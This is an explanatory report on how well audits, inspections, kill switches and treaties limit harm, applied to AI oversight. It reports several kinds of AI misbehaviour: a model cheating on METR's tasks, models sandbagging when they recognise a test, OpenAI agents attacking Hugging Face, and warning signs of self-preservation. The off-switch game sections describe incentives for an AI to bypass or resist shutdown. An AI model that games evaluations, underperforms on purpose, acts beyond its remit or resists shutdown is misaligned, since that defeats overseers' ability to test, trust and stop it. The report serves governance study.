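For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

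False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the project summary. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The regulator had cut off water or electricity at almost 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

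Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or rechecking. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Even under the new system, about three plants in ten filed no audit, although the regulator could close a plant for that. Some claimed that the rule didn't apply to them.

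The 28% compares better audits with bad ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of having audits at all. A different package might also have done more. But the figure shows how far an audit system can fall short of what it could achieve, even when the harm is familiar and the tests work.

### Do inspectors look in the right place?

Government safety inspections follow the same five steps, except that the state employs the inspector. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that had a random inspection with 409 similar ones that didn't. Inspection reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, though the margins of error are wide (95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% and 8% to 51%, respectively). The researchers found no evidence that inspected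 firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The word "randomized" in the study's title needs a qualification. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't have the list from which the state drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, but the department rates the evidence as moderate because something else could have contributed to the difference.

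A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), makes the result more believable. It examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%.

The 9% effect comes from studies that measure what happens when an inspector visits a particular workplace. Firms that weren't visited may also have been careful because they knew an inspector could come. A country that abolished inspections might therefore see injuries rise by much more than 9%.

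These studies count against the idea that severity alone makes an audit weaker. In California the cost of injuries fell by more than their number, which suggests that expensive injuries fell most, although the confidence intervals overlap. In Gujarat the worst polluters made the largest cuts. But both studies cover familiar harms over a fairly narrow range of severity, so they don't show how well audits would work against catastrophes.

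Inspections prevent more harm when inspectors know where to look. Johnson and colleagues calculate that federal inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most. Going where they expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. But inspectors need some record of past injuries to predict where the most will occur.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the inspection rate for some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reports that the regulator became more than twice as likely to cite these plants for violations, but no more likely to identify the extreme polluters. Counting visits and citations would therefore have made the programme look like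 a success.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

An auditor looking for an unprecedented AI harm has a harder job than the random inspectors, who at least knew what a violation looked like when they reached the right plant. The auditor may have no past cases to help decide which model, team or kind of task to examine first, so extra audits may help less than expected.

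### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, a law on automated hiring tools, in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

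The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool accepts 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. *Null Compliance* points out that this captures only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants could still get a clean report. The city chose a standard that doesn't cover this harm, even though it is well known.

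The law does not cover some hiring tools. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rules apply when an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law therefore seems not to apply to an employer who gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight.

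The consequence step is weaker still. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under city guidance, employers don't have to act on a bad result. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation of the law, but using a tool that did badly in its audit is not a violation. State law may partly fill that gap. An amendment signed in December 2025 expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A published audit could help someone bring such a claim, which could give employers with poor results a reason to avoid publishing.

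The latest official review, released by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City staff had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. DLA Piper says the city has accepted most of the recommendations.

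By November 2026 the department was becoming more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability by blaming their technology. The department's largest recent settlement, of $131.5 million, was over delivery workers' pay, not hiring software. More staff should mean fewer missed complaints and better checks on published audits, but widening the standard would take a change in the rules.

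None of these figures measures discrimination, so we can't calculate the law's effectiveness the way we can for pollution or injuries. But they show several places where an audit system can lose effectiveness even when people understand the harm and have a simple formula for measuring it.

### Frontier developers write much of their own standard

Auditors of the most advanced AI models have a less settled standard to work from. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%.

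Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They focused on categories already identified, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework and still learn nothing about a danger outside those categories.

The frameworks were also vague about the dangers they did cover. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable threshold. The frameworks often used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. An auditor can hardly ever find that a company has broken a commitment worded this vaguely. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

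Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. They also say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But these documents now matter in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A vague promise is harder to break, so companies may fare better under the law if they promise less.

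### What a failed test can't show

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that the model lacks it. A model that breaks into a well-protected test server can break into at least some servers. If a model fails, the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong software or too little time, and someone else may succeed with the same model a month later. Repeated failures make it less likely that the model has the ability, but they can't rule it out, and they provide little evidence about attacks the tester didn't think to try.

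A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, and Stelling and colleagues list such "sandbagging" among the ways AI could undermine risk management. Audits in Gujarat had a similar weakness, because plants knew the date of each visit in advance and could have run their pollution controls only on that day. The regulator could fix that with surprise visits. Disguising a test of a model is harder, because the test has to be realistic enough to look like ordinary use and safe enough that nobody gets hurt.

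Even a test that a model seems to pass can be hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

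At 40 hours a week, the figures range from less than two days' work to nearly seven weeks' work. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that could do a week's work, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on the lowest figure and covered on the other two. More measurements wouldn't settle the matter, because the disagreement is over what a cheated task shows. Evaluators who count it as a failure assume the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while those who count it as a success assume that it could have, or that cheating is itself the ability that matters.

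METR did not regard the figures as robust. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and both of the higher figures are well above that. The measurement failed because the model had become too capable for the test, not because the auditor failed to foresee a harm. Long tasks and cheating were both familiar problems by June 2026.

### Would deeper access raise the ceiling?

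Regulators have recently gained more power to do their own checks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger penalty than any in New York's hiring law.

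The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection in court if an approved private body had certified their models. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The Gujarat experiment suggests that certifiers under a scheme like SB 813's would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them. A state register wouldn't remove that reason unless someone also checked the certifiers' work.

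In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could follow a model through training and see how staff respond to warning signs, which they can't do if they only get the finished model for two weeks.

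Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much assurance their audits offer. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The labels would be useful because the word "audit" can now cover both a quick check and a year-long investigation.

How much deeper access improves an audit depends on which step limits the audit most. Suppose an outside auditor can access only half of the relevant evidence and every other factor in the formula is 90%. The audit then removes 33% of the risk, and raising access to 90% increases that to 59%. If the standard covers only a tenth of the risk because most possible failures are unforeseen, the same improvement in access raises effectiveness from about 4% to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but they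 show why access helps most with harms that someone has already described.

That calculation slightly undervalues embedded evaluators because it assumes that the standard stays the same. People who spend months inside a company may notice behaviour that nobody thought to list. Once they describe it, the harm is no longer unforeseen, and others can write a test for it. This may be the best reason to have them there. But they need time to explore, and a contract limited to checking whether the company followed its own framework wouldn't provide it.

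Deeper access also doesn't by itself solve measurement problems like METR's. An evaluator with every log from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would still have to decide how to count the cheating. The logs might help, for example by showing how close the model came to an honest solution before it cheated, but evaluators would still need to agree on a rule for scoring those attempts.

Evaluators may also become too close to the companies they check. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in their own study, the same audit firms became more honest when someone other than the client chose them, paid them and checked their work. A developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily may keep control of the selection, payment and checking. It could then quietly replace a difficult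 evaluator, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire a more obliging auditor the following year.

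## When can a kill switch stop the harm?

Auditors usually work before anything has gone wrong, so they can take weeks. Someone who has to stop a system that is already doing damage may have only minutes. People use the term "kill switch" for at least four ways of doing this:

- stopping one system, such as a hiring tool or a trading program
- withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it
- cutting off the computing power at a data centre where a model runs
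- halting the development of advanced AI in one country or worldwide

All four depend on the same conditions. Someone has to notice the fault and have the authority to act, the stop command has to reach every copy of the system, the consequences of stopping have to be acceptable, and the harm has to end when the system stops.

| Switch | Who notices and decides | Does the command reach every copy? | Cost of stopping | Does the harm end? |
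|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one system | The organisation using it | Usually, if it runs in one place | Lost business for one organisation | Often |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, or a regulator | Yes on the developer's own servers, no for downloaded copies | Every customer loses the service | Only if the harm needs continued access |
| Cut computing power | The data centre's owner, or a government | Only copies in that data centre | Unrelated customers lose service too | Only if no copy runs elsewhere |
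| Halt development | Governments, probably by agreement | Only if they know where the advanced chips are | Very high, possibly for years | It prevents new systems, but existing ones need a separate order |

### Buttons, withdrawals and power cuts

The AI Act requires a stop button for individual systems, and only in uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the button or a similar procedure must let the people overseeing the system halt it in a safe state. The safe state matters because a self-driving car that cuts its engine in the fast lane is still dangerous.

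The article also requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to spot anomalies, stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much, and override or reverse that output. It sets no time limit for stopping the system. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

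A developer can fairly easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google, which paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. It also describes OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. But anyone who already has a copy of open-source software can keep running it, so such a restriction works only on organisations that obey it.

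Cutting power at a data centre doesn't depend on the software responding to a shutdown command, but it may not stop every copy of a model. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so the owner of one can stop only the copies running there.

### Every hour of delay counts

The harm a system does before it stops has three parts:

total harm = harm before anyone notices + harm while people decide + harm while they carry out the decision

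Suppose a fault affects one computer at first and the number doubles every hour. If it takes three hours to notice, the fault has reached 8 computers. Two hours of deciding bring the number to 32, and one more hour to carry out the order brings it to 64. Half of the damage happens in the last hour, after everyone has agreed to stop. In general,

systems affected = systems affected at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

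| Doubling time | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 times | 64 times | 16.8 million times |
| 6 hours | 1.1 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 24 hours | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |

A real fault eventually runs out of computers to affect, so the damage can't keep doubling. Until then, if the damage doubles every hour, saving an hour at any stage of the response halves the final damage. An operator who can't detect faults any faster may get the same benefit by letting the night shift use the kill switch without waiting for a manager's approval.

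Some harms build slowly. If a biased hiring tool unfairly rejects 20 people a day, taking an extra day to decide whether to shut it off adds 20 people. But if nobody notices the bias until the yearly audit, the tool will have unfairly rejected 5,000 people over 250 working days. In this case, nearly all the benefit comes from detecting the harm sooner.

Neither severity nor novelty appears in the formula, though both can affect the delay.

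A government may not learn of an AI incident until the legal deadline for reporting it. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, and two days under the EU's code of practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can stop its own model long before it files a report. If it doesn't, a harm that doubles every hour could be far beyond control by the time the government learns of it.

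### Knight Capital and the circuit breakers

Automated systems in financial markets have been failing at speed for years, and the records of these failures are unusually precise. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent out orders without stopping. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades.

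The firm owned the servers and had the right to turn them off. But nobody acted on the 97 automated emails mentioning an error that were sent to staff before the market opened, and the firm had no adequate procedure for such an emergency. While looking for the cause, staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a cut-off after five minutes would have prevented nearly 90% of it. Knight's switch could have been highly effective against this familiar kind of harm, but it failed because people were slow to notice the fault and then misunderstood it. Stopping the trades also didn't undo them. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions that it had to close at a loss.

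Stock exchanges reduce decision time with circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, a Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, sooner than any human committee could have met. A joint report by two US regulators found that prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One event can't prove, though, that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

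Later evidence is mixed. American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 but suspended it after it closed the market early on two days in its first week. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the economists Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model how this can happen. In their model, investors expect a halt as prices approach the limit and change their behaviour, which makes prices more likely to reach the limit.

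An exchange can automate the decision to halt trading because it knows to watch prices. It has decades of data on price falls, so it can set the limit just beyond the falls seen on ordinary bad days. Someone who wanted an automatic breaker for an unprecedented AI failure would first have to guess which measurement the failure would change.

### Nine days in July

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

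Hugging Face knew it was under attack and could defend its own servers, but it had no authority over the agents. OpenAI could turn the agents off, but it took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that they were responsible. Until then, OpenAI could not have used a kill switch to stop the attack, however fast the switch was. Hugging Face's defences ended the attack a week before OpenAI identified the agents as the cause.

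If Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself and the number of affected systems had doubled every day, that number would have grown 512-fold in nine days. This is one case, and OpenAI may well be faster next time. But it suggests that a kill switch is much less useful when the people who see the harm can't quickly reach, or even identify, the people who control the system.

### When the harm outlasts the system

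Even a kill switch that works instantly can't recall a stolen database that has already been copied, or stop an infection that an AI system helped someone start. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, 2025) counts such lasting harm as persistence.

A kill switch can't prevent harm that is already set in motion when someone uses it. If 80% of a harm will follow from events that occur before anyone could notice, even a perfect switch can prevent at most 20% of it. Once someone has released a pathogen, a switch may prevent almost none of the resulting harm, although withdrawing the model could still stop a second attacker from using it.

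How well a kill switch can work doesn't depend directly on how severe or new the harm is. A leak of private photographs is a familiar harm and much less severe than a pandemic, yet nobody can reverse it. An AI system that attacked a power grid could do far more damage, but a fast switch could prevent most of it if the attack needed the system to keep running.

### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system does nothing to stop people from switching it off. A capable agent might have a reason to interfere, whatever its goal, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) works out mathematically when an AI system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

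Their game has a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot has three choices:

- **Act at once.** It bypasses the human, and the result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** The human can allow it, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

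By design, the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore filters out the bad cases, and the robot's incentive to wait is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The incentive is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad.

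For example, suppose the robot puts a 70% chance on the action being worth +10 and a 30% chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting for a rational human to decide is worth 7, because the human blocks every bad case. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, even though it is fairly confident in its plan.

But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5, which is still better than the 4 the robot gets by ignoring the human. At 30% the two options are equal, and beyond that ignoring the human is better. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot has a reason to wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan would wait only for a human who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

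Sometimes a robot should be designed to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a robot could be wrongly certain about what people want. If it has no doubt, it gains nothing from their corrections and may lose something when they make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people err mostly on unimportant decisions and rarely make serious mistakes. If that were true, a catastrophic proposal would be the easiest kind to refuse. The assumption seems reasonable for a severe danger that people recognise, but an unprecedented one may look harmless until it is too late. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and works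 out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the AI assistant has code written for one of the two. Only the human knows which system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

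| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human can't tell which code it is asking to run. The human's best policy is then to agree on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, because old-system code can do little damage. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. So even with a perfectly loyal assistant and a perfectly rational human, the best policy bypasses the off switch half the time.

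Telling the human everything the assistant knows solves the problem completely, because the assistant can then always defer without any loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, can make the assistant defer less often in the best joint policy. Better information never lowers the pair's expected payoff, so the two may do better overall while the human has less control. That is a bad outcome for a developer who wants the switch to protect against an error in the AI system's goals.

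The largest assumption in both versions of the game is that the AI system aims at what is good for the human. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have already seen warning signs of self-preservation in advanced models.

### RAND's last resorts

The hardest case for any kill switch is an AI system that resists and has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways of fighting such a system. Vermeer chose options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

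One way to stop an AI system is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows can cut its strength tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer adds that the pulse would have to damage the AI system more than it damaged people's ability to fight back.

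Another option is to shut down the internet, but the network has few central points to attack. The United States might be able to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of its 12 main operators have their headquarters there. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

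The remaining option is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other options but highly speculative. To win, such a tool might need so much independence that people couldn't control it either. A tool kept under human control might lose, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to run on whatever computers it could find.

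Vermeer suggests layering several methods but doubts that even this would be enough. One capable system might defeat several layers at once. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

The paper is exploratory and deliberately considers extreme cases. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better if the targets were known. So it doesn't show that nobody could ever stop a rogue AI system, but it does make a good case against waiting until the system is everywhere and then hoping that one government can shut it down.

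### Who would give the order?

Switching off a widely used AI system by mistake could be very expensive. A simple rule is to stop when the expected harm prevented exceeds the cost of stopping, which means when

probability that the danger is real > cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent

If a day's shutdown costs a company $2 million and might prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.2%. If shutting down the internet costs $1 trillion and might prevent $10 trillion in damage, the probability has to be above 10%. Greater severity therefore justifies a shutdown on weaker evidence only if the cost of the shutdown rises more slowly than the damage it might prevent. The probability is harder to estimate when the harm is new and there are no past cases. Two sensible officials might put it at 0.1% and 5%, and in the first example only the second official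 would order the shutdown.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to write down who must alert whom, and to rehearse those alerts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a rehearsal for governments that RAND ran four times. People acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to interpret a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response.

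China's general emergency system already covers AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI developers and authorities could do in each phase. Before an emergency, developers would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit to precautions at each threshold. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for signs that an AI system was copying itself. In a crisis, developers would suspend access to the model, including for their own staff, and computing companies would cut off the hardware it needed to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame,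 and everyone would practise for the next emergency.

The proposals address several of the conditions for a working switch by naming who should watch and who should act. They mostly concern prevention, which Zhang and colleagues compare to building with fire-resistant materials instead of adding fire escapes. The proposals give no estimate of how quickly a developer or computing company could carry out a shutdown, so the timing formula can't be applied to them.

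### Building the switch before it is needed

The largest switch anyone has proposed would stop AI development itself. Barnett and Scher describe it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of the present course. Their "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. They would like governments to use it, but they mainly ask governments to build it so that they have the option. It could have several levels, from a short pause in certain activities to a long global ban.

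Preparing early could remove much of the delay in using a kill switch. Officials would already know where the advanced chips are, who can order a shutdown and how to check that people obey, so they wouldn't have to settle those questions in a crisis. MIRI's *Summary* of the work says that building the infrastructure could take years. If that work started only after the alarm, no emergency procedure could make up for the late start.

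MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. People who doubt the danger could accept this as a precaution, but governments would have to monitor computing that also has many harmless uses, and somebody would have the power to shut down a major industry. Barnett and Scher recognise that someone might seize that power illegitimately, or that an AI system might use the switch to shut down other AI systems. They argue that a switch under shared international control carries less risk of tyranny than one country's dominance over AI, but that comparison is fair only if one of the two is going to happen.

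Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher call for research on who should control the switch, how to balance false alarms against missed ones, and which parts must exist well in advance. They suggest that a first version might work only inside the United States, while a worldwide halt would depend on agreements between governments.

AI could spread so far that no off switch would work. MIRI thinks controlling chips is promising now because the supply chain is brittle, but will be much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. Similarly, an authority can't be sure of stopping every copy of a model that people have already downloaded if it doesn't know who has one.

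## Do treaties work, and could one cover a danger not yet seen?

To halt AI development worldwide, governments would have to agree to a halt and then comply with it. States have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, so there is a large record to study, but researchers have measured the results of very few.

### The general record

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research on what treaties achieve. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine. The final analysis covered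 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Child labour rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, while a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with one of the largest improvements in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

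The team also looked at four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers a plausible reason. Trade partners exchange concessions, so a country that breaks its word can lose what it got in return, but nobody has similar leverage over a government that mistreats its own citizens.

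A treaty with no measurable effect may still have had one. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show a benefit, and when nearly every country joins a treaty, few outsiders are left to compare with. The team also converted every result into a z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is, so the synthesis can't supply a percentage for the effectiveness formula.

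Studies found the largest effects when they measured a treaty's impact from signing, much smaller effects when they measured it from ratification, and none when they measured it from the date the treaty became law. Poirier thinks the negotiations and the attention they attract may change behaviour more than the law does. But states might also sign when they have already decided to change.

### Would they have behaved anyway?

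Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states mostly comply with treaties, but often because the treaty asks for little more than they would have done without it. An extreme example would be a treaty among landlocked countries against building aircraft carriers, which would achieve nothing even though every country complied.

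Political scientists debate whether treaties constrain states or screen them. A treaty constrains a state if it changes what the state does, and it screens if it only separates states that are already willing to comply from those that aren't. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) raised screening as an objection to earlier research on an International Monetary Fund treaty. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. This logic seems right, but a researcher still has to separate the two effects to say how much a treaty achieved.

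The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty works. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member government: one that never wanted a bomb and joins gladly, one that wants a bomb but joins under pressure and is then hindered by inspectors, and one that inherits the treaty from a predecessor and regrets it. All three look the same in the data, and all have reason to pose as the first kind. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

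The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt, in 2016. They matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. A non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If each year is independent, the chances over ten years are about 50% and 11%.

The treaty's effectiveness would then be 1 − 1.14/6.65, or 83%. This assumes that members would have behaved like the matched outsiders without the treaty. If their chance would have been only 3% a year, effectiveness drops to 62%, and if it would have been 1.14% anyway, the treaty did nothing. CSIS notes that hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty seems to have helped, but the 83% estimate is uncertain and quite possibly too high.

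### Four treaties compared

We can learn little about any one treaty from an average over 53 of them. The treaties most like a possible AI treaty are the ones that restrict a dangerous technology.

| Treaty | Severity of the harm | Novelty when states agreed | Can outsiders check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Severe, over decades | Foreseen, with the first signs visible | Easily | Members phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances |
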